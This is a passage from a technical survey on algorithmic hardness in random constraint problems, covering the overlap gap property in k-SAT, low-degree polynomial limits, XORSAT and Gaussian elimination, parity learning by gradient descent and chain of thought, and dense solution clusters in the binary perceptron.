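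With a million variables, the jump would change 228,000 of them in response to one new clause out of about 650 billion.

The argument shows that a stable algorithm fails even if it runs for exponential time. An exhaustive search that returns the first solution in alphabetical order always succeeds, so it must be unstable. Somewhere along the path, a single new clause makes it return a solution far from the previous one.

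### From pairs to groups and trees

Pairs of solutions give too weak a bound. For large k, one can choose x small enough that H(x) is negligible but large enough that (1 − x)^k is also negligible. The bracket is then about ln 2 − 2α/2^k, which is negative only when α exceeds half of 2^k ln 2. At k = 20 this threshold is 363,000, more than twice Fix's limit.

Below this density, some pairs of solutions are at intermediate distances, though they may be a tiny minority. Clustering allows for these exceptions because it describes all but an exponentially small share of the solutions. But they undermine the continuity argument, since an algorithm might produce exactly those exceptional solutions. Even without a gap in the distances between solutions, no efficient algorithm is known for densities between Fix's limit and half of 2^k ln 2.

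Larger groups, in which m solutions are all roughly the same small distance apart, give a stronger bound. There are not many more such groups of assignments than single assignments, but all m members must satisfy every clause. The exponent becomes about ln 2 − mα/2^k, so the groups disappear when α exceeds (2^k ln 2)/m. Kızıldağ proved in *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* that this threshold is exact when k grows at least as fast as a suitable multiple of ln N. Below it, groups of m solutions exist at every common distance up to half the variables.

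To prove a barrier using such a group, one starts with m copies of a formula and gradually changes each into its own independent formula. A stable algorithm's m outputs start identical and end far apart. If the distances between the outputs grow at nearly the same rate, all the distances enter the forbidden range together.

This method first proved a barrier matching the performance of known algorithms on another problem, finding a large set of nodes, no two of them linked, in a sparse random graph. Known efficient algorithms find sets about half as large as the largest. Using pairs of such sets, Gamarnik and Sudan proved that local algorithms, which decide on each node from its immediate surroundings, cannot exceed about 85% of the maximum. Rahman and Virág used larger groups of sets to lower this limit to 50%, which local algorithms do reach.

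For k-SAT, Kızıldağ's result implies that equally spaced groups can match Fix's limit only if their size m grows with k, to about k ln 2 / ln k. Gamarnik and Sudan had used such groups for a variant in which every clause needs at least one true and one false entry. Their bound was too high by a factor of about ln k because they could only roughly estimate how often the members of a group violate the same clause.

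Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, removed this factor with a less regular group of k + 1 solutions, built up one at a time. For each variable, they look at which earlier solutions agree with each other, and ask how uncertain the new solution's value remains once this pattern is known. They require the average uncertainty to be β ln k / k, with β in a fixed range. If the density is κ · 2^k ln k / k, adding a solution changes the exponent by at most about

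$$\frac{\ln k}{k}\left[\beta-\kappa\left(1-\beta e^{-(\beta-1)}\right)\right].$$

The first term counts the choices for the new solution, and the second accounts for the requirement that it also satisfy every clause. The change is negative if κ exceeds β/(1 − βe^{−(β−1)}). This expression is smallest at β ≈ 3.51, where it equals about 4.911. For any larger κ, each added solution lowers the exponent by an amount of order ln k / k. After k additions the total reduction is of order ln k, which for large k exceeds the ln 2 from the choice of the first assignment, so such groups do not exist.

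A stable algorithm would still produce such a group. Bresler and Huang change the formula one entry at a time and go through the whole formula k times. They start the group with the first output, then repeatedly add the next output whose β falls in the forbidden range. β cannot skip this range because it starts at 0 and moves in small steps, while every solution of a formula independent of the earlier ones has a β above the range.

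Trees of solutions give sharper results for spin glasses, models from physics in which one chooses N signs to maximise a random polynomial. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, describes how Huang and Sellke let a random instance branch repeatedly, with each branch changing independently of the others. The outputs of a stable algorithm then form a tree that can branch at any overlap. Huang and Sellke proved that every such tree contains at least one solution whose value is no better than a certain threshold. Known algorithms reach that threshold, so the bound is exact. Kızıldağ points out that the proof applies only if the overlaps between outputs are almost non-random, which low-degree polynomials do not guarantee.

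### What low-degree polynomials cannot do

Bresler and Huang's theorem concerns algorithms that compute polynomials of the formula. The input is a string of zeros and ones, in which each entry records whether a particular variable or negated variable stands at a particular position in a particular clause. The algorithm computes N polynomials of these entries, one for each variable, each of degree at most D. A value of at least 1 sets that variable to true, a value of at most −1 sets it to false, and anything in between counts as an error.

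A degree-1 polynomial can, for example, count how often x₅ appears in the formula and subtract how often ¬x₅ appears, which amounts to giving x₅ the value that satisfies more clauses. Higher-degree polynomials can also depend on combinations of entries, such as two clauses that share a variable.

For any κ above 4.911 and all sufficiently large k, such polynomials provably cannot reliably solve random formulas with κ · 2^k ln k / k clauses per variable, even if their degree is as large as a small constant times N / ln N. The result holds even if a procedure with unlimited computing power can then correct a fraction of order 1/k of the variables, and the final assignment may still violate a tiny fraction of the clauses.

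The theorem covers the following algorithms:

- Fix
- belief propagation and survey propagation with decimation, if the number of message-passing rounds stays bounded or grows slowly
- local algorithms, which set each variable from the clauses within a fixed number of steps

Low-degree polynomials can also imitate the first phase of Fix, which produces an assignment that differs from a solution on at most a fraction k^−12 of the variables. If errors of this size are allowed, they succeed at densities below 2^k ln k / k, so their limit lies between this density and 4.911 times it. Bresler and Huang conjecture that the true factor is 1, but their method cannot prove a factor below about 1.7 without new ideas. Gamarnik describes the k-SAT bound as tight, which is right only up to a constant factor.

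Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein (2020), in *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems*, give a broader reason to study these polynomials. In many statistical problems with a hidden signal, polynomials of degree about ln N detect the signal in the same range as the best known efficient algorithms. Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein also proved a limit for gradient descent on a spin glass with continuous variables. Two runs on slightly different instances drift apart only gradually, so short runs are stable and cannot get near the optimum. They proved this for running times up to a small constant times N, and conjecture that the noisy version of gradient descent would need exponential time.

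In Bresler and Huang's theorem, "reliably" means with a failure probability below roughly N^(−cD), for some constant c. The proof requires this because its continuity argument works only if the algorithm succeeds on every formula along the path. The theorem therefore does not rule out a polynomial that solves 99% of formulas.

*Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (Huang and Sellke, 2025) closed this loophole. Suppose an algorithm solves a random formula with probability p. Altering a common formula twice, independently, gives two related formulas. Given the common formula, the algorithm solves each with some probability q, independently of the other, so it solves both with probability q². The average of q over common formulas is p, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the algorithm solves both with overall probability at least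 p².

Huang and Sellke apply the same reasoning to longer and longer paths and also require every step to be stable. If u is the probability of an unstable step and p² > u, the algorithm succeeds along a path of K steps, with every step stable, with probability at least (p² − u)^(2K). That probability is at most the probability that the gap is absent, which is exponentially small in N, so p tends to zero for any degree that grows more slowly than N.

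Neither theorem specifies how large k must be for it to hold. At k = 20, multiplying Fix's limit by 4.911 gives 771,000, which is above the satisfiability threshold, so the bound excludes none of the densities where solutions exist. Going by the formulas alone, the bound first drops below the threshold at k = 22, and at k = 100 it covers the upper two-thirds of those densities. The bound is therefore not evidence of a hard phase in 3-SAT or 4-SAT.

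### Does a gap make a problem hard?

By the early 2020s, many researchers treated the overlap gap property as evidence against all efficient algorithms, not only stable ones. Random equations modulo two were a known exception, but most researchers attributed this to the equations' algebraic structure.

Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, found an exception that does not depend on algebra. It is the problem of finding the shortest path between two nodes of a random graph, a standard topic in introductory algorithms courses. Each pair of the graph's n nodes is linked with probability C ln n / n, where C is a constant above 1. With high probability, any two paths of nearly minimal length are either identical or share almost no links.

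The reason is that two paths sharing, say, half their links have to separate and meet again, which creates a short loop near one of the two end nodes. Random graphs of this kind have so few short loops that one is unlikely to be there. Nearly shortest paths in two independent graphs also share almost no links. The continuity argument therefore applies, and no stable algorithm can find short paths reliably.

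Low-degree polynomials can nevertheless find a shortest path. The product of the entries for a path's links, each 0 or 1, is 1 if the whole path is present and 0 otherwise. Adding up these products over all paths of the shortest length that use a given link shows whether that link lies on a shortest path. The degree is about the length of the path, which is of order ln n / ln ln n. With a million nodes and C = 2, the path has four or five links. Li and Schramm proved that this method succeeds with probability tending to one. They also proved that polynomials of any fixed degree D fail with at least a small probability that does not vanish as n grows. The two results are compatible because the second rules out only near-perfect reliability.

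The shortest-path example does not affect the theorems about k-SAT, because they concern specific classes of algorithms. According to *Ultrametric OGP* (2026), the example refutes a general link between gaps and hardness, but a gap can still be decisive for particular algorithms or problems. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) adds that the example does not undermine low-degree polynomials as a guide to difficulty, since they solve this easy problem. For search problems without a hidden solution, according to that survey, the only known way to prove limits on low-degree polynomials was through a gap. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) has since proved a limit on stable algorithms without using a gap.

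Li and Schramm asked what extra condition would make the gap a good sign of hardness. Huang and Sellke published an answer two months later, based on the probability p that the gap is absent. They expect algorithms to need a running time of at least (1/p)^c, for some constant c > 0, so their tentative test for hardness is that p shrinks faster than any power of N.

In random k-SAT, p is exponentially small in N, so the rule predicts exponential running time. The rule also fits the search for large groups of mutually linked nodes in a graph where each pair has a link with probability one half. In that problem, p is about e^(−c(ln N)²) and the best known algorithms take time e^(c′(ln N)²), where c and c′ are constants. In the shortest-path problem, the gap is absent whenever a link joins the two end nodes directly. This happens with probability C ln n / n, so p is at least this large and the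 rule never predicts more than polynomial time. The shortest-path problem is therefore not a counterexample to the rule.

The rule is still a heuristic. Equations modulo two are a counterexample, and it depends on the assumption that polynomials of degree D are about as powerful as algorithms with running time exponential in D, which is false in general.

Li and Schramm also question whether stable algorithms are the right algorithms to study. When small changes to a problem move its good solutions far away, stable methods are a poor choice, and their failure may be little evidence that other methods, such as linear programming, also fail. The objection applies well to shortest paths, because the standard algorithms for them are unstable. It is weaker for k-SAT, where low-degree polynomials can imitate the main phase of the best proven algorithm, and no efficient algorithm, stable or unstable,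 has been proven to succeed at higher densities.

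## Equations modulo two: random XORSAT and learning a parity

Gaussian elimination, a standard method of linear algebra, solves random equations modulo two quickly despite their frozen clusters and overlap gap. The same equations describe a learning problem in which a network must learn which of its input bits determine the label. Elimination is also fast on this problem if every label is correct, but gradient descent can be extremely slow.

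### Solving a small system

In random 3-XORSAT, the N variables take the values 0 and 1, and each of the M constraints fixes the sum of three variables modulo two. In other words, it determines whether the number of ones among them is even or odd. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical name for addition modulo two.) To generate an equation, one picks three distinct variables at random and tosses a coin for the right-hand side. Here is a system with four variables:

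$$\begin{aligned} x_1 + x_2 + x_3 &= 1 \\ x_1 + x_2 + x_4 &= 0 \\ x_1 + x_3 + x_4 &= 1 \end{aligned}$$

Gaussian elimination adds equations together so that variables cancel, since 1 + 1 = 0 modulo two:

1. Adding the first equation to the second cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves x₃ + x₄ = 1.
2. Adding the first equation to the third cancels x₁ and x₃ and leaves x₂ + x₄ = 0.
3. x₄ can now take either value. If it is 0, then x₃ = 1, x₂ = 0 and, from the first equation, x₁ = 0. If it is 1, then x₃ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0.

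The solutions are therefore 0010 and 0101. With N variables, the method takes at most about N³ operations, whatever the density. If the equations contradict each other, the method produces the equation 0 = 1.

### Where the thresholds come from

As in the binary perceptron, each constraint halves the average number of solutions, so the first-moment bound puts the satisfiability threshold at most at 1. Monasson finds the true value by first simplifying the system. If a variable appears in only one equation, one can remove that equation, because the variable can be set later to satisfy it. Other variables may then appear in only one equation, so the process repeats. Below a density of 0.818, it removes every equation, and adding the equations back in reverse order gives a solution in time proportional to N.

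Above a density of 0.818 a core remains, in which every variable appears at least twice. Each solution of the core extends to a cluster of solutions of the original system. The core has solutions as long as it has more variables than equations, which is true up to 0.918, the satisfiability threshold.

For N = 1,000 and a density of 0.85, Monasson's formulas give a core of about 511 variables and 468 equations, and so about 2^43 clusters. The full system has about 2^150 solutions, or about 2^107 per cluster. In every cluster, about 820 of the 1,000 variables are frozen. The frozen share jumps from zero to about 72% at a density of 0.818, whereas typical 3-SAT solutions freeze only well after they have split into clusters.

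Ibrahimi, Kanoria and colleagues proved in *The set of solutions of random XORSAT formulae* (2011) that the solutions split into clusters exactly where the core appears. Below that density, any two solutions are connected by steps that each change at most a power of ln N variables. Above it, solutions in different clusters differ in a number of variables proportional to N. This was the first random constraint problem with a proven sharp clustering threshold. The clustered range widens as the equations get longer. According to *Relationship between clustering and algorithmic phase transitions in the random k-XORSAT model* (2007), with k variables per equation, clustering begins at about ln k / k for large k, while the satisfiability threshold approaches 1.

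### Why local search stalls and elimination does not

*Relaxation and Metastability in the RandomWalkSAT search procedure* points out that changing one variable makes every satisfied equation containing it unsatisfied, and vice versa. A satisfied 3-SAT clause often stays satisfied after such a change, because another of its variables keeps it true.

In the small system above, the assignment 1011 violates only the first equation, but changing any single variable to repair it breaks another. Every variable appears in at least two equations, so the last change before a solution must repair at least two violated equations at once. A search with one violation left must therefore create more before it can finish. For example, it can change x₁, which leaves two violations, and then x₄, which repairs both. A greedy search gets stuck at 6 of the 16 assignments. In the core of a large system, every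 variable also appears in at least two equations, and the clusters are far apart, with no solutions in between.

Clustering is only part of the trouble, though. Monasson analyses a simple random walk, which repeatedly picks a violated equation and changes one of its variables. This repairs the chosen equation, but the variable also appears in about 3α others. If a fraction e of all equations is violated, the average change in the number of violations per step is about

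$$-1 + 3\alpha(1-2e).$$

At the start, the violated fraction e is 1/2, and each step repairs about as many of the other equations as it breaks. Near a solution, each step repairs one equation and breaks about 3α. If α exceeds 1/3, the violated fraction stops falling at ½(1 − 1/(3α)), which is about 30% at a density of 0.85. After that, the walk reaches a solution only through a rare fluctuation, which takes exponential time. The calculation is approximate, but simulations also put the limit at a density of about 1/3.

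| Method | Fast up to a density of |
|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.33 |
| Backtracking search, guessing a random variable | 0.67 |
| Backtracking search, guessing within the shortest equation | 0.75 |
| Setting equations aside | 0.818 |
| Gaussian elimination | any density |

The first three methods fail while the solutions still form a single connected group, so clusters cannot be what stops them.

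WalkSAT also does badly. Guidetti and Young (2011), in *Complexity of several constraint satisfaction problems using the heuristic, classical, algorithm, WalkSAT*, ran it on three NP-complete problems and two versions of 3-XORSAT, using only instances with exactly one solution. On the harder XORSAT version, the typical number of steps grew as e^(0.107N) even with the best settings, so every 22 extra variables made the search about ten times longer. On the easiest NP-complete problem, it grew only as e^(0.021N). The two XORSAT versions were the hardest of the five problems for WalkSAT, though they were the only ones with a known polynomial algorithm.

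*Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem* (Yung, 2024) studies algorithms that set variables one at a time, using only the equations within a fixed distance of each variable. It proves that when equations have at least 13 variables, algorithms of this kind that use belief propagation or survey propagation fail at every density between the clustering and satisfiability thresholds. The proof applies the overlap gap argument to the core alone, because the gap appears there at much lower densities than in the full system. No known algorithm works in that range in time proportional to N, so clustering may mark a limit for linear-time algorithms, although polynomial-time algorithms still work there.

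Gaussian elimination avoids this difficulty because it rewrites the equations instead of moving through assignments. Adding one equation to another leaves the set of solutions unchanged, so the distances between solutions do not affect the method.

Gaussian elimination finds a solution only if all the equations can hold at once. Above the satisfiability threshold, one might instead look for an assignment that satisfies as many equations as possible, but elimination is of little use for this. A random guess satisfies half the equations on average. Monasson notes that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than half of the achievable number of satisfied equations on every system, unless all NP-complete problems have polynomial algorithms.

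### Learning a parity from examples

In parity learning, each input consists of n random bits. The label is the parity of the same k bits in every input, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find out which k bits determine the label.

Let $w_i$ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it does not. A correctly labelled example then becomes a linear equation modulo two,

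$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n = y,$$

in which the input x and the label y are known and the weights are the unknowns. For instance, the input 1110 with label 1 becomes w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1. Adding the inputs 1101 with label 0 and 1011 with label 1 produces exactly the small system above. Its two solutions mean that the label is either bit 3 by itself or the parity of bits 2 and 4. The input 1111 would settle the matter, because its label is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

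This is a teacher and student problem, so the true hidden set satisfies every equation and more examples only help. Each random example rules out a given wrong candidate with probability 1/2. There are fewer than 2^n wrong candidates, so after n + 10 examples the chance that any remain is below 1 in 1,000. Elimination then finds the hidden set in about n³ operations. A learner that knows k needs fewer examples. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets, and 20 examples single out the right one about 98% of the time, although the learner may have to check the sets one by one to find it.

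Elimination breaks down when some labels are wrong. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the chance that 50 examples are all correct is about 0.5%, and for 1,000 examples it is around 10^−46. Adding equations also compounds the errors, so the sum of 20 such equations is wrong 49% of the time and is almost useless.

The data still determine the answer, because the true set's parity matches about 90% of the labels and any other set's matches about half. But researchers believe that the number of steps needed to find the true set grows as n to a power proportional to k, even at very low noise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trace this conjecture to 2003 and note that several cryptographic schemes depend on it. For a fixed k, checking every set takes polynomial time, though this quickly becomes impractical as k increases. If k grows with n,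 the conjecture implies that noisy parity has a hard phase.

### Why gradients carry almost no signal

Writing bits and labels as +1 and −1 turns a parity into a product. Suppose the hidden parity is x₁x₂x₃ and the learner guesses x₁x₂x₄. Multiplying the two gives x₃x₄, because the squares of x₁ and x₂ are 1. This product is +1 exactly half the time, so the guess agrees with half the labels, even though two of its three bits are right. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so the accuracy of a wrong guess doesn't show the learner how many of its bits are right.

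Gradients have the same weakness. With a squared loss, the only part of the average gradient that depends on the hidden set is the average of the label times the gradient of the network's output. Each component thus measures how strongly some function g of the input correlates with the hidden parity. Because parities are uncorrelated, the squares of g's correlations with all $\binom{n}{k}$ of them add up to at most the average of g². If that average is at most 1, the typical correlation is at most

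$$\binom{n}{k}^{-1/2}.$$

For n = 50 and k = 3, this correlation is 1/140, and distinguishing it from zero takes about 20,000 examples. For n = 100 and k = 50, it is about 3 × 10^−15, far below the rounding error of the arithmetic used in most training.

Michael Kearns's statistical query model turns this into a lower bound. In this model, the learner sees no individual examples and can only request the average of some function of input and label, which is returned with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on large batches fits this model, since its gradients are averages. Suppose every reply is the average that uniformly random labels would give. By the sum of squares above, this reply is off by more than τ for at most 1/τ² possible parities, so each query rules out at most that many sets. At a constant tolerance, the number of queries must therefore be at least proportional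 to $\binom{n}{k}$, which is of order n^k for fixed k. The bound does not apply to elimination, which combines individual equations instead of averages.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended this kind of bound to gradients computed from a finite training set, for k proportional to n. Their proof allows for worst-case errors in the gradients, which ordinary rounding errors may not resemble.

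### Hidden progress in ordinary training

In 2022, Barak and colleagues tested how close standard training comes to the lower bound. They used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, and drew new examples for every batch. Their networks included:

- two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units
- single units with a zigzag or sine-shaped response
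- transformers, the design behind large language models
- networks that multiply k weighted sums of the input

For n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4, each type of network reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs at some learning rate. Transformers needed batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, in line with the lower bound, but the exponent increased for larger n.

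With n = 50 and k = 3, the error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly to zero. The network did not seem to be finding the solution by random search. A random search is more likely to end on its first try than on any other single try, but none of a million training runs finished early. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, and much less on which examples the run drew.

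Barak and colleagues found the explanation in a small difference between gradients. A simple example is a single unit that starts with all weights equal to 1 and outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient for the weight on bit i is, up to sign, the average of $y\,x_i$ over all inputs, counting those without a positive sum as zero. If i is one of the hidden bits, $y\,x_i$ is the parity of the other k − 1. Otherwise it is a parity of k + 1 bits, which correlates more weakly with the sign of the sum. For n = 51 and k = 4, the gradient is about 0.0011 for a hidden bit and 0.00007 for any other. Training slowly amplifies this difference, and the weights move steadily away from their starting values while the loss stays flat.

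The error drops suddenly at the end because the weights grow faster as they get larger. In the networks that multiply k sums, each hidden bit's weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 weights. For k = 3 and equal weights, this means dw/dt = w², so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the first doubling takes about half of the total time. For a version of these networks, Barak and colleagues proved that as n grows, the error stays above 49% for almost all of the training time. The drop is a transition in training time and does not mean that the problem itself has become easy, whereas a recovery problem does become easy when the number of examples crosses a threshold.

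### Targets that build up in steps

A parity is hard for gradient descent because it offers nothing to learn on the way. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on the same four hidden bits, numbered 1 to 4 here for convenience:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4, \qquad h_2 = x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

The first target is called a staircase. Its label correlates with x₁ and no other single bit, so the gradient immediately picks out x₁. Once some units respond to x₁, the network can detect products of x₁ with one more bit, and among these only x₁x₂ correlates with the label. The network finds the third and fourth bits in the same way, and each stage has at most n candidates. The second target's label correlates with no single bit, pair or triple, so training has to find all four bits together, out of about n⁴/24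 possible sets.

Leap complexity measures this difference. For a given order of the target's terms, the leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces. The leap of the target is the smallest leap of any order. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the lone product. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the best order is the one shown, which introduces one, two and then four new variables, so the leap is 4.

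Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, up to logarithmic factors, standard networks need about n^(leap−1) training steps, or about n if the leap is 1. The conjecture does not cover rare coincidences among the coefficients. For n = 100, ignoring constants, the staircase would take on the order of 100 steps and the product a million. They proved a version for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. For targets with one hidden direction and Gaussian inputs, the quantity corresponding to the leap is the information exponent. In an experiment with n = 100 and a target whose terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, the error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of bits.

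Uneven inputs can help in a similar way. If each bit is independently +1 three-quarters of the time, a parity of three bits has a covariance of about 0.19 with each of those bits and zero with every other bit. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) notes that neural networks provably learn parities under certain uneven distributions for this reason. The lower bounds above apply to uniformly random inputs.

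### Supervising the intermediate steps

Another way to provide a staircase is to train a model to write out partial results before its answer, a format called chain of thought. For a parity, the partial results can be the first hidden bit, then the parity of the first two, and so on. Each result includes one more hidden bit than the previous one, so the model only has to find one new bit at a time.

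Kim and Suzuki arrange the steps as a binary tree, so a parity of eight bits becomes seven parities of two bits. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer then learns any such parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate results. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses the same effect in a task made of linked three-bit parities. Revealing the earlier answers leaves only two unknown bits in each parity, which should reduce the number of examples needed to roughly the length of the sequence.

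Models trained with steps usually depend on them. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained on parity with a chain of steps were always right at lengths from 8 to 256, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the experimenters erased the chain. Transformers trained on final answers alone reached 66% accuracy at length 8 and 50% at longer lengths. Yet in 15 of 18 runs, transformers learned to answer without a chain if training also supplied running targets along the way. The networks could therefore compute parity directly, and the difficulty was finding the right weights.

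Removing the steps gradually also works. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn in polynomial time to write out the steps and then, as training drops them one at a time, to give the parity directly. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network with n = 25, k = 12 and 10% of the final labels wrong, supplying the partial parities as extra inputs. Direct training failed, but gradual removal and training on a mixture of all the stages at once both succeeded. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for k proportional to n, using a transformer with log₂ k layers and slightly more than n² examples per stage.

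The order of the steps matters too. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on parities of 50 to 90 hidden bits out of 100. The number of examples needed barely depended on k when every example listed the hidden bits in the same order, but grew almost linearly with k when the order varied at random between examples.

These methods do not solve the original problem, because whoever writes the steps must already know the hidden bits. Two consecutive steps differ by exactly one hidden bit, so a learner could identify that bit by comparing the steps with the input, which replaces one hard search for all k bits with k easy searches. With n = 25, ten examples would leave a wrong candidate in any one of these searches only about 2% of the time.

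### Hard for gradient descent or hard for every algorithm

Flipping 10% of the labels multiplies every correlation with the label by 0.8, so a method that relies on averages needs about 1.6 times as many examples to detect the same signal. This is a minor change for gradient descent, but it makes Gaussian elimination fail. A long plateau in the loss is therefore, by itself, evidence only about the training method, since it can occur both on noiseless parity, which elimination solves in about n³ operations, and on noisy parity, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm when k grows with n.

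Whether parity is hard for gradient descent depends on the network and on how precise the gradients are. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent on a specially constructed network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination, which learns noiseless parity. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which assume gradients that are averaged over many examples or contain errors. A precise gradient from a single example can carry that example's full equation. Abbe and colleagues exclude such constructions from their conjecture by requiring fully connected networks whose random initial weights favour no direction. These networks are much closer to the ones people train, and nobody has found a way for them to learn a large parity from its labels alone.

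## The binary perceptron: rare clusters of solutions that algorithms find

Several simple learning rules can fit a binary perceptron to large training sets with random labels, even though almost all of its solutions are isolated, which should make them hard to find at any density.

### The storage problem and its capacity

The storage problem asks for N weights, each +1 or −1, that reproduce coin-toss labels for αN inputs, each consisting of N random signs.

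Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated the capacity, about 0.833, in 1989 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. The method calculates the average of ln Z, where Z is the number of solutions. Taking the logarithm first stops rare training sets from dominating the average. Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, goes through the calculation, which runs roughly as follows:

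1. Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, so write ln Z as the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to zero.
2. For a whole number n, Zⁿ counts the ways to choose n solutions of the same training set. Its average is a sum over all groups of n weight vectors, in which each group contributes the probability that all its members fit the data.
3. For large N, this probability depends only on the overlaps within the group. Two weight vectors with overlap q both get a random example right with probability 1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π), which rises from 1/4 for unrelated vectors to 1/2 for identical ones.
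4. Assume that every pair in the group has the same overlap, and find the value that dominates the sum.
5. Extend the resulting formula from whole numbers n to n = 0.

The last two steps are not rigorous, although mathematicians have since proved part of the result. The calculation gives the typical logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by N. This value falls from ln 2 at density zero to 0 at a density of about 0.833. That density is the capacity, because a negative value would mean fewer than one solution.

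Just below capacity, two typical solutions of the binary perceptron still differ on about 22% of their weights. If the weights can instead take any real value, the capacity is 2, and the set of solutions shrinks towards a single point as the density approaches it.

### Why typical solutions are isolated

In 2014, Huang and Kabashima used the replica method to calculate how many solutions lie at a given distance from a typical one. At every positive density, they found that the closest other solution differs from the typical one in a number of weights proportional to N.

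A rough count shows why. Two weight vectors that differ on a fraction d of their weights disagree on a random input with probability arccos(1 − 2d)/π. For a perceptron with 10,000 weights, changing ten of a solution's weights makes this probability about 2%. With 5,000 examples, the changed perceptron therefore misclassifies about 100 on average, and the chance that it misclassifies none is about 10^−44. There are about 3 × 10^33 ways to choose the ten weights, so the expected number of solutions at this distance is about 2 × 10^−11.

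The conclusion holds for any amount of data. For small d, the expected number of broken examples is proportional to αN√d, while the logarithm of the number of choices is about Nd ln(1/d). The first quantity is larger when d is small enough, however low the density α.

A typical cluster in the binary perceptron is a single weight vector, so all its weights are frozen, whereas clusters in 3-SAT contain many solutions and only some of the variables freeze. If frozen clusters block efficient search, the problem should be hard at every density above zero. Zecchina and Perrupato compare this landscape to a golf course, where nothing on the surrounding grass leads a ball towards the hole. Simulated annealing also gets stuck in weight vectors that make a few errors and that no small change improves, and there are exponentially many of these.

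### Heuristics that succeed anyway

*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four heuristics that fit random labels in time almost proportional to N. The densities below are estimates from simulations.

| Heuristic | How it works | Highest density |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced max-sum | Like reinforced belief propagation, but based on the best assignments instead of averages over all of them | 0.75 |
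| Reinforced belief propagation | Estimates each weight by message passing and gradually commits it to the value it already favours | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| SBPI | A simplified version that sees one example at a time and keeps a small hidden counter for each weight | 0.69 |
| CP+R | A further simplification that reinforces weights at random | 0.69 |

The last two are simple enough that Baldassi and colleagues consider them plausible for biological synapses. Both reach more than 80% of the capacity without calculating anything about how the solutions are arranged.

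The solutions these heuristics find have many others nearby. At a density of 0.4, Baldassi and colleagues started from a solution found by SBPI for a network of 1,001 weights and changed one weight at a time, accepting only changes that kept every label correct. Such walks can travel a distance proportional to N, whereas a walk from a typical solution could not take even the first step. The number of solutions around the starting point also grew exponentially with N. Calculations about typical solutions miss solutions of this kind because they make up a vanishing share of the total.

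### Counting solutions by their neighbours

To find these rare solutions in theory, Baldassi and colleagues changed how much each solution counts. Let $\mathcal{N}(\tilde w, d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from a reference solution $\tilde w$ on a fraction d of the weights. The reweighted count is

$$Z(d,y)=\sum_{\text{solutions }\tilde w}\mathcal{N}(\tilde w,d)^{\,y}.$$

With y = 0, every solution counts once. Larger values of y give more weight to solutions with many neighbours at distance d. Suppose a million solutions have 10 neighbours each and another hundred have 10,000 each. With y = 1, the million contribute 10^7 in total and the hundred contribute 10^6, so the million still dominate. With y = 2, the million contribute 10^8 and the hundred contribute 10^10, so the hundred dominate.

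The local entropy is the logarithm of the number of neighbours, divided by N:

$$S(d)=\frac{1}{N}\ln \mathcal{N}(\tilde w,d).$$

Its average over the reweighted solutions describes the surroundings of the solutions that the chosen y weights most heavily. Baldassi and colleagues calculated this average with the replica method, again assuming a simple pattern of overlaps. They raised y to the point beyond which the calculation would give fewer than one reference solution, which is impossible. This selects the most densely surrounded solutions that the calculation can describe.

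Local entropy cannot exceed −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d), its value if every weight vector at distance d were a solution. Around a typical solution, the calculated local entropy is negative at small distances, so no solutions exist there. The curve around the densest solutions is positive at small distances for every density below 0.833 and almost coincides with the upper limit, so nearly every weight vector close to such a solution is also a solution. This dense core shrinks as examples are added, and its size reaches zero at the capacity.

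### The change at a density of 0.77

Up to a density of about 0.77, the local entropy around the densest solutions rises steadily with distance until it joins the curve for typical solutions. Above 0.77, the local entropy around the densest solutions rises, dips and rises again. From about 0.79, it is negative at some distances.

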